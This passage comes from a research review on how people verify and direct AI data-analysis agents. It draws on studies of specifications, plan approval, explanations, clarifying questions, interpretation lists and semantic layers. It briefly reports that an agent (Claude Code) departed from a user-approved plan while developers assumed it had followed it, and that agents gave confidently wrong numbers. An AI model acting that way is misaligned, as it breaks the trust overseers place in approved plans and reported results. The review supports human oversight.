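Users' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. The four assistant users with usable audio said something positive on 23 tasks, and 10 of those tasks ended in a wrong answer. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 36 people who worked on programming tasks with an agent. The agent sometimes wrote code with a silent defect, which participants often missed while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some misinterpreted the evidence they had.

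### What people check when nobody tells them to

Either the instructions or the task required all of these participants to look for mistakes. Ordinary users may not look at all. Lee, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, watched 20 people with no training in data visualization use ChatGPT to make and interpret charts. Across 60 sessions, they recorded only three attempts to verify the data or the calculations. Participants mostly reacted when a chart looked wrong.

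Some of the problems were invisible. Two participants made nearly identical charts of movie budgets and earnings over time, but the charts showed opposite trends because ChatGPT had plotted the average for each year in one and the total in the other, without indicating which. Both trends can be correct. If 10 movies earn $50 million each in one year and 20 earn $40 million each in a later year, the average falls while the total rises from $500 million to $800 million.

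A specification would have to state which calculation ChatGPT used. But several participants trusted ChatGPT because its charts looked clear, and it's uncertain whether they would have considered the word "average" in a field of the specification.

Experts working on their own data check much more. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. The scientists used Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own images. All ten went back to the images to judge the agent's work and said that a full explanation with code would not be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see.

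One scientist had told the agent which marker each image channel showed, but realized from a preview that the order was wrong and corrected it. Another, who knew the data, reviewed some unusually large cells that the agent had flagged and decided that they were normal for that tissue. They were actually a sign that the agent had chosen a method of finding cell boundaries that didn't suit the tissue.

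Hugie and colleagues did not measure how many errors the scientists caught, but their observations suggest that written fields may not satisfy people who know their data well. A specification might work better with a sample of the rows it covers, so that a retailer could see, for example, whether they include pending refunds.

### Approving a plan before it runs

Users would have to judge a specification before they saw any result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this kind of review with 248 people. The tasks were everyday errands rather than data analysis, and an agent carried them out in a simulation. The agent first showed a step-by-step plan, which about half of the participants could edit and the others could only read. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

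The researchers had chosen three tasks with flawed plans and three with good ones, and they scored every plan from 1 to 5:

| Task | Score of original plan | Readers who trusted it | Average score where people could edit | Correct results when the agent worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 80–89% | 2.3–2.4 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79–89% | 2.9 | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90–97% | 2.7–2.9 | 44% |
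| Set alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 4.3–4.8 | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 84–87% | 4.6–4.8 | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 | 6% |

The ranges cover two groups, one that could intervene while the agent carried out the plan and one that could not. The trust column includes only people who could not edit the plan.

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the good ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, because the agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time despite its flawed plan. The flaw in the currency plan was also hard for an outsider to recognize. The plan included both transactions, so readers had little reason to object, but it put them in one step and the agent then carried out only one of them.

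For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was good, but the agent usually then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving a plan is of limited use if the agent makes important choices afterwards. A compiled specification leaves less room for such choices.

Letting users edit the plan helped in one case and did harm in others. It raised the share of correct currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it lowered the average quality of all three plans that were good to begin with, and correct results on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not intervene later.

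Outside the laboratory, some software developers assumed that their agents had followed the plan and judged the quality of the output by how good the plan seemed (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). This saves them from reviewing the code, but it fails whenever the agent departs from the plan, as Claude Code did in Inguglia's test.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

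A written account of an analysis could make people less likely to notice a wrong interpretation if they take its presence as a sign that the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI model. Some of the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation or links to sources.

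Explanations made people more likely to rely on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources and self-contradictory explanations made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Virk and Liu cite an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations also made people more likely to accept incorrect advice.

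The explanations in Kim's experiment gave reasons to believe the answer. A specification only describes what the agent will compute, so it may be less persuasive. A wrong entry may also contradict the question, and visible contradictions made people more careful. Hugie and colleagues mention research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations did reduce over-reliance when checking them was worth the effort. A short form takes less effort to check than a page of text or code. No one has tested whether these differences are enough to prevent over-reliance on specifications.

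For the most relevant study, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyzes records of website visits. When a user points at a number in its answer, a panel shows the steps that produced it, such as "filter by age 25–40". The researchers tested these panels in two experiments with 90 people each. One group saw only the chatbot's statements, another also saw the code and its output, and the third saw the panels.

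In the first experiment, all ten statements were correct. Participants rated the statements' accuracy from −3 to +3, and the average rating was 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with panels. Both kinds of explanation made people more willing to believe true statements.

In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. Two misreported a computed value; in one, "1,844 times higher" became "over 2,000 times higher". The other two came from analyses that were missing a filter. One was that email brought in about 45% of the traffic from people aged 45 to 70, but the analysis had included visitors of every age.

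| What participants saw | Rating of correct statements | Rating of incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statements and code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statements and panels, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The panels seem to have worked very well, but the result is hard to interpret because red marks showed participants where the errors were. In ordinary use, a program would have to detect the errors before marking them, and the automated checkers that Gathani and colleagues tested missed about a third of them. The experiment also measured how accurate each statement seemed to participants rather than how many errors they detected. It averaged the ratings over all four errors, so it gives no separate result for missing filters.

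The group with code saw no red marks, and its ratings of wrong statements averaged close to zero. They were more doubtful than people who saw only the statements, so unmarked evidence helped somewhat. But they rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80, compared with 0.77 in the group with panels, although both groups saw the same four errors.

### Could an empty field reveal an omission?

The panel for the statement about email left out the step that should have selected visitors aged 45 to 70. Without the red marks, a reader would have had to notice that no step mentioned age. Virk and Liu's participants tended to miss this kind of omission.

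A specification could present the same analysis differently, by giving every important choice a field and requiring an entry even when the agent had done nothing:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of visits from each source |
| Ages included | All |
| Rows excluded | None |

In this form, the omission becomes an explicit error, because the entry "All" contradicts the question's "45 to 70". People noticed explicit errors more often than missing elements. A field that reads "Rows excluded: none" might likewise remind the head of finance that pending refunds should have been left out. This hypothesis follows from the studies above, but none of them tested it. PSL currently lets a specification omit the scope, in which case it covers all the data.

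It might fail for several reasons. Readers could start to treat "none" as routine and skip over it, especially in a long form. The form can also reveal only the omissions its designers anticipated, so "Holidays considered: none" won't appear unless someone thought to include a field for holidays. And people can miss an error even when it is explicit, as half of the participants in the first survey did when they overlooked the single price of $1,000.

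A fairly simple experiment could test the idea. Each participant would read a scenario that gave them a specific goal, such as finding where completed refunds reduce revenue most. They would then review one specification, which might be missing a necessary filter. One version of the form would leave out unused fields, and the other would show them with the entry "none". Neither would mark errors.

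The researchers would need to count both the omissions people caught and their needless objections to correct specifications, because a form full of "none" could make readers suspicious of everything. They would also need to check whether the corrected specification matched the intention. If 50% of people caught the omission without the extra fields and 70% caught it with them, the experiment would need about 93 people per version reviewing a faulty specification to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

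## When is it better to ask, to show several interpretations or to fix definitions in advance?

With a specification, the reader still has to spot a wrong entry, and readers often don't. An agent can instead ask the user about an open choice before it starts, or work out several interpretations and let the user pick one. A company can also define its common terms before anyone asks a question. All of these take time, so the best option depends on how likely a misreading is and how much harm it would do.

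### One question, answered truthfully

In one condition of the Ambig-DS experiments, agents working on prediction tasks with a missing target or metric could ask for help. Stoisser and colleagues let each agent look through the data, but not fit any models, and then write either one question of under 50 words or "NONE". Another model, Claude Haiku 4.6, had the missing information and answered truthfully in a sentence or two. It answered only what the agent asked, so an agent that asked how to split the data wouldn't learn which column to predict.

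The question recovered most of the score that agents had lost on the tasks with a missing target:

| Model | Share of the lost score regained | Wrong target, unable to ask | Wrong target, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 60% | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 63% | 24% |

On the tasks with a missing metric, every model came within 0.01 of its score on the clear version. One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. Without the metric, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted yes-or-no answers, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340. After it learned that the metric was based on how probabilities are ranked, it scored 0.609.

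The two OpenAI models gained less on tasks with missing targets, although they nearly always asked a question. GPT-5.4 Nano asked one on every such task and still predicted the wrong column in 18% of them. It must sometimes have asked about something else or failed to use the answer.

Stoisser and colleagues caution that the setup is idealized. A real colleague may be slow, unsure or wrong, but could also answer a follow-up question, which this experiment didn't allow.

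### Knowing when to ask

An agent that asks about everything soon becomes a nuisance, so Stoisser and colleagues also counted questions on the clear versions of the tasks. They compared two prompts. The permissive one told the agent that it could ask one question or write "NONE". The conservative one added that it should ask only if the prompt and data couldn't settle the task, and that unnecessary questions would count against it. Each cell below gives the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asked, followed by the share of clear ones:

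| Model | Missing target, permissive | Missing target, conservative | Missing metric, permissive | Missing metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
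| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |

A perfect agent would score 100% / 0% everywhere. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and prompt was well calibrated on both kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the conservative prompt came closest, but it failed to ask about 30% of the missing metrics. With the same prompt, Gemini 3 Flash did almost perfectly on the missing targets but asked about only 16% of the missing metrics.

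The prompts changed how readily the agents asked questions, but not how well they told incomplete tasks from complete ones. With the permissive prompt, many questions on clear tasks were about things that didn't matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about style preferences on 88% of the clear tasks in the target set, and Gemini 3 Flash asked for guidance outside the permitted topics on 85% of the clear tasks in the metric set.

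The conservative prompt works only if the agent notices the gap, and a missing metric is harder to notice than a missing target. An agent that overlooks the gap will conclude that it can solve the task, so it will follow the instruction by saying nothing. A missing date range in an ordinary data question is probably more like the missing metric.

### Conversations with a simulated user

Real users can answer more than one question. ConDABench, released by Dutta and colleagues in October 2025, tests whole conversations using 1,420 problems built from published articles. GPT-4o plays the user and can see the question, the data and the code behind the expected answer, but not the answer itself. If the agent asks what counts as a low-budget film, the simulated user finds the threshold in the code and replies. The simulated user gives information only when asked, and the conversation ends as soon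 as the agent gives a final answer, even a wrong one.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored only 54% on the 103 problems that had taken the code-writing agent at least three attempts during construction. Newer models generally solved more problems in fewer turns. o3 and o4-mini did well with short conversations, while GPT-4.1 reached a similarly high accuracy with much longer ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro also had long conversations but scored lower.

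Dutta and colleagues conclude that models are getting better at solving problems with less interaction, but not necessarily at long collaboration. This trend is hard to judge because an agent that works out the answer from the data, and so has no reason to ask, finishes as quickly and scores the same as one that happens to guess the author's threshold. The guess would have misled a user who had another threshold in mind.

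The simulated user can also answer every question about the method, because the code had to settle each choice. A real user who types "low-budget" may never have thought about a threshold. Dutta and colleagues note that their benchmark leaves out users who change their minds and open requests such as "Give me some insights about this data."

### Listing the interpretations

To answer an open question, users have to know what they want and put it into words. With a list, they only have to recognize it. In *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) use the request "return the rating of each hotel", which could mean star ratings, guest reviews or both. Their system handles such requests in three steps:

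1. A language model lists all the meanings it can find. It usually finds only the ones it favors.
2. A second model reads the question, the database and the list, and adds any missing meanings. If there are none, it writes "All interpretations are covered."
3. A third model turns each meaning into an SQL query.

Only the second model needed special training. To find meanings missing from the first model's list, Saparina and Lapata ran queries for the listed meanings and compared the results with those of the correct queries. If a correct query's results matched none of the others, the list had missed its meaning, and the second model learned to supply it.

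They tested the system on the AmbiQT and AMBROSIA benchmarks. The table shows how often each method found every valid answer to an ambiguous question:

| Method | AmbiQT | AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the queries directly | 12% | 1% |
| One model lists meanings, another writes the queries | 26% | 17% |
| The same, with missing meanings added | 53% | 19% |
| People write the meanings, a model writes the queries | Not tested | 49% |

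The first row isn't a fair baseline, because a larger model that specializes in code wrote the queries in the other three. The second and third rows differ only in the added meanings, which doubled the score on AmbiQT, the source of the training examples, but hardly helped on AMBROSIA. Asking the first model to correct its own list reduced the scores to 14% and 6%.

The last row shows that writing the queries is also a bottleneck. Even with a complete list of meanings, the third model wrote the full set of correct queries only half the time. These are 2024 models, and newer systems do considerably better, but a list is useful only if the answer beside each meaning is right.

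AIR, the method that Yin and colleagues published in October 2026, needs no special training and checks whether the alternatives matter. They illustrate it with "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas":

1. One agent states the likeliest reading, which is that both the programs and the spas cost $150.
2. A second agent has to find a different reading that the wording supports. Here, the price applies only to the wellness programs. The agent repeats this until it finds nothing new or the list has five readings.
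3. The system writes and runs a query for each reading and drops any that returns the same result as another. The two readings here return two rows and six rows, so it keeps both.
4. The system shows the user both readings with their results and asks which one they meant.

Yin and colleagues counted how often a system returned every valid answer and nothing else. With the full database available, AIR did so for 216 of 440 AMBROSIA questions (49%), and IntentRL, which was trained on that benchmark, did so for 89 (20%). IntentRL covers more valid readings, but it always writes five queries. It returned more distinct answers than there were valid readings on 76% of the questions, compared with 33% for AIR. Since most of the 440 questions had only one valid reading, many of the extra answers would have made users choose between readings unnecessarily.

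AIR also did better than IntentRL when the models saw only the schema, as a company might require for privacy. AIR found every valid answer for 70% of the questions, compared with 66% for IntentRL.

AIR took about 40 seconds per question, mostly because the second agent was slow. Yin and colleagues didn't test whether people understand the choices it offers. They consider a missed ambiguity worse than a false alarm, because it can lead to a wrong answer that nobody notices, while a false alarm adds only one extra exchange. So they advise companies worried about missed ambiguities to let the second agent suggest less likely readings.

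Dropping interpretations with identical results makes sense for a question asked once, but not for a recurring report. In the retailer example, if each query returned only the name of the region, AIR would drop one of the two measures that give North as the answer. A user who then picked North might save a query that uses the wrong measure.

A list of interpretations has one clear advantage over a single specification, which is that it shows the reader the alternatives. The head of finance who reads "orders returned ÷ orders" has to think of refunds as a share of revenue unaided, whereas a list shows both measures and the different regions they give. Nobody has tested whether this reduces misreadings in practice, and the alternatives in Virk and Liu's survey had mixed effects.

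Listing interpretations has drawbacks too. Three open choices with three options each produce 27 interpretations, more than most people will read. If the results appear next to the interpretations, someone who already blames the South can easily choose the measure that supports that view.

### Agreeing on definitions first

If many people ask about revenue, it is better to define it once so that each of them doesn't have to settle what it means. A semantic layer stores such definitions for shared use. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* describes it as a formal mapping between the terms people use and the database's tables and columns. The agent then has to match a question to an agreed definition instead of inventing one.

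In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) write that such a store usually contains formulas for measures, the table to use for each type of question, explanations of how tables connect, notes on oddities in the data, and rules for vague words. For example, it may state that revenue comes from online sales and excludes canceled orders, or that "region" means where the customer lives, not where the store is.

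A semantic layer can take two forms. In one, the agent requests a measure by name and a fixed program builds the query from the stored definition, much as the compiler does from a specification. In the other, the agent reads the definitions in a document and then writes its own query, so it can depart from them.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the second form. Both work at Cube, which sells semantic layers, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100 questions about a retail database, first with only the schema and then with a short document of definitions that the researchers had written for the database. Accuracy was 45.5–50.5% with only the schema and 67.7–68.7% with the definitions. Differences between the models were not statistically significant in either condition.

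The gain is large, but almost a third of the answers were still wrong. An older study they cite, on 60 questions about drug safety at Bayer, found a much larger gain. GPT-4 answered 8.3% correctly from the schema alone and 78.3% with a document explaining the business context. The gain probably depends on how much the schema leaves unexplained and how well the document anticipates the questions.

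The first form may also make failures easier for users to see. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which systems with a semantic layer usually failed by declining to answer, while those that wrote SQL freely gave wrong numbers with confidence.

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) combined the two forms in a system for car-dealership reports. The agent reads the definitions and writes SQL, and a program then checks the query against them. Suppose a database has one row for each item on a repair order. If the agent counts rows when the user wants the number of orders, the program rejects the query and explains why, and the agent gets up to three chances to fix it. These checks enforced required filters and access rules with no violations on any of four models, and the system used about five times as many tokens as writing SQL directly. The lack of violations is less impressive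 than it sounds, because Pillai used the same checks to score the results.

The system was less reliable on tasks that required judgment. Even the strongest model sometimes failed to refuse a request for a measure with no approved definition, such as customer lifetime value, or to ask for clarification when it should have. A program can check whether a query follows a definition, but the agent still has to decide which definition the user meant.

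Even if the retailer defined returned orders, return rate and refunds as a share of revenue perfectly, "Which region has the worse returns problem?" would still be ambiguous. If it added a rule that a "returns problem" always means the return rate, everyone would get the same answer, South, but the head of finance would have even less reason to doubt it because it follows the official definition. Fixed definitions work best for terms that should mean the same thing to everyone, and less well for words like "worse", whose meaning depends on who is asking.

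### A simple cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's interpretation is wrong, and *L* the cost of acting on it. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking pays when

*p* × *L* > cost of the question

Reviewing a specification helps only if the reader catches the error. If *d* is the chance of that, review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > reading time

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a misreading costs 30 minutes, readers catch 30% of errors, and both a question and a review take 2 minutes:

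| Chance of a wrong interpretation | Expected saving from asking | Expected saving from reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 10% | 3 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

If the chance of a misreading is 40%, asking and reviewing are both worth their 2 minutes. At 10%, only asking is. Under these assumptions, asking becomes worthwhile above about 7%, and reviewing above about 22%.

The consequences of a misreading matter just as much as its likelihood. If using the wrong region would waste ten hours of work, reviewing is worthwhile even when the chance of a misreading is a little over 1%.

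The rule favors asking because it assumes that the agent asks about the right thing. In Ambig-DS, the two OpenAI models chose the wrong target about 62% less often when they could ask, and the other models did so at least 90% less often. If a question prevents only 62% of misreadings, then at *p* = 10% it saves an expected 1.9 minutes instead of 3, which is slightly less than the time the question takes.

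An agent that can't tell which questions are open also wastes the user's time on clear ones. Suppose a team asks 100 questions, 20 of them underspecified, and the agent guesses wrong on half of those. If every question it asks about an underspecified request settles the matter, three of the asking patterns from the missing-metric tasks would give these results:

| Asking pattern (underspecified / clear) | Questions asked | Time spent | Time saved | Net saving |
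|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100%, like Claude Haiku 4.5 with the permissive prompt | 100 | 200 minutes | 300 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 70% / 0%, like Gemini 3.1 Pro with the conservative prompt | 14 | 28 minutes | 210 minutes | 182 minutes |
| 5% / 5%, like Claude Haiku 4.5 with the conservative prompt | 5 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

Given these costs, asking every time is far better than hardly ever asking, although users might not put up with it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists lost trust among the drawbacks of asking, along with the interruption and the wait for a reply.

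Their experiments also suggest that extra questions bring diminishing returns. They removed details from 100 tasks in which an agent had to use various software tools, and supplied a simulated user who knew the details. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 percentage points. When they told it that the user was sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and its progress rose by 25.6 points. Each additional question therefore added about half as much progress, on average, as the first 124. These weren't data-analysis tasks, but additional questions probably become less useful in data analysis too.

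Unlike a clarifying question or a set of interpretations, a definition can be written once and used for many questions. If a company spends 20 hours writing definitions, and they lower the chance of a misreading that wastes 30 minutes by 20 percentage points, they save 6 minutes per question on average. They make up the writing time after 200 questions, not counting the time needed to keep them up to date. Fixing a definition in advance therefore makes sense for revenue, but not for a term that one person will use once.

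### Combining the approaches

A specification could record where each entry came from, so that the user needs to consider only the guesses:

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Region | The question |
| Revenue | Excludes canceled orders | Company definition |
| Measure | Amount refunded ÷ revenue | Guess |
| Period | All dates | Guess |

The agent could then test its guesses by running the alternatives, as AIR does. Switching the measure to the share of orders returned changes the answer from North to South, so the agent should ask: "Do you mean the region that refunds more of its revenue (North) or the one where customers return more of their orders (South)?" If North is also worse for last quarter alone, the agent doesn't need to ask about the period for a one-time answer and can leave it marked as a guess. The user then answers one question instead of checking a whole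 form.

None of these studies tested this combination, and it depends on agents detecting when they are guessing. Matsnev's experiments give some reason to doubt that they can do this reliably. Clarification improved overall when the agent rated how incomplete each request was, but at the standard threshold, GPT-5.1 asked about only 48% of the incomplete requests in the household simulation and 11% of those in the online shop. If a data-analysis agent marked its guesses equally poorly, users would trust the unmarked fields too much.

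It would be safer to treat every entry as a guess unless the agent quotes words from the question or names a company definition as its source. A fixed program could confirm that the quoted words or the definition exist, but not that they support the entry, so an agent might still quote "worse returns problem" as its source for counting returned orders.
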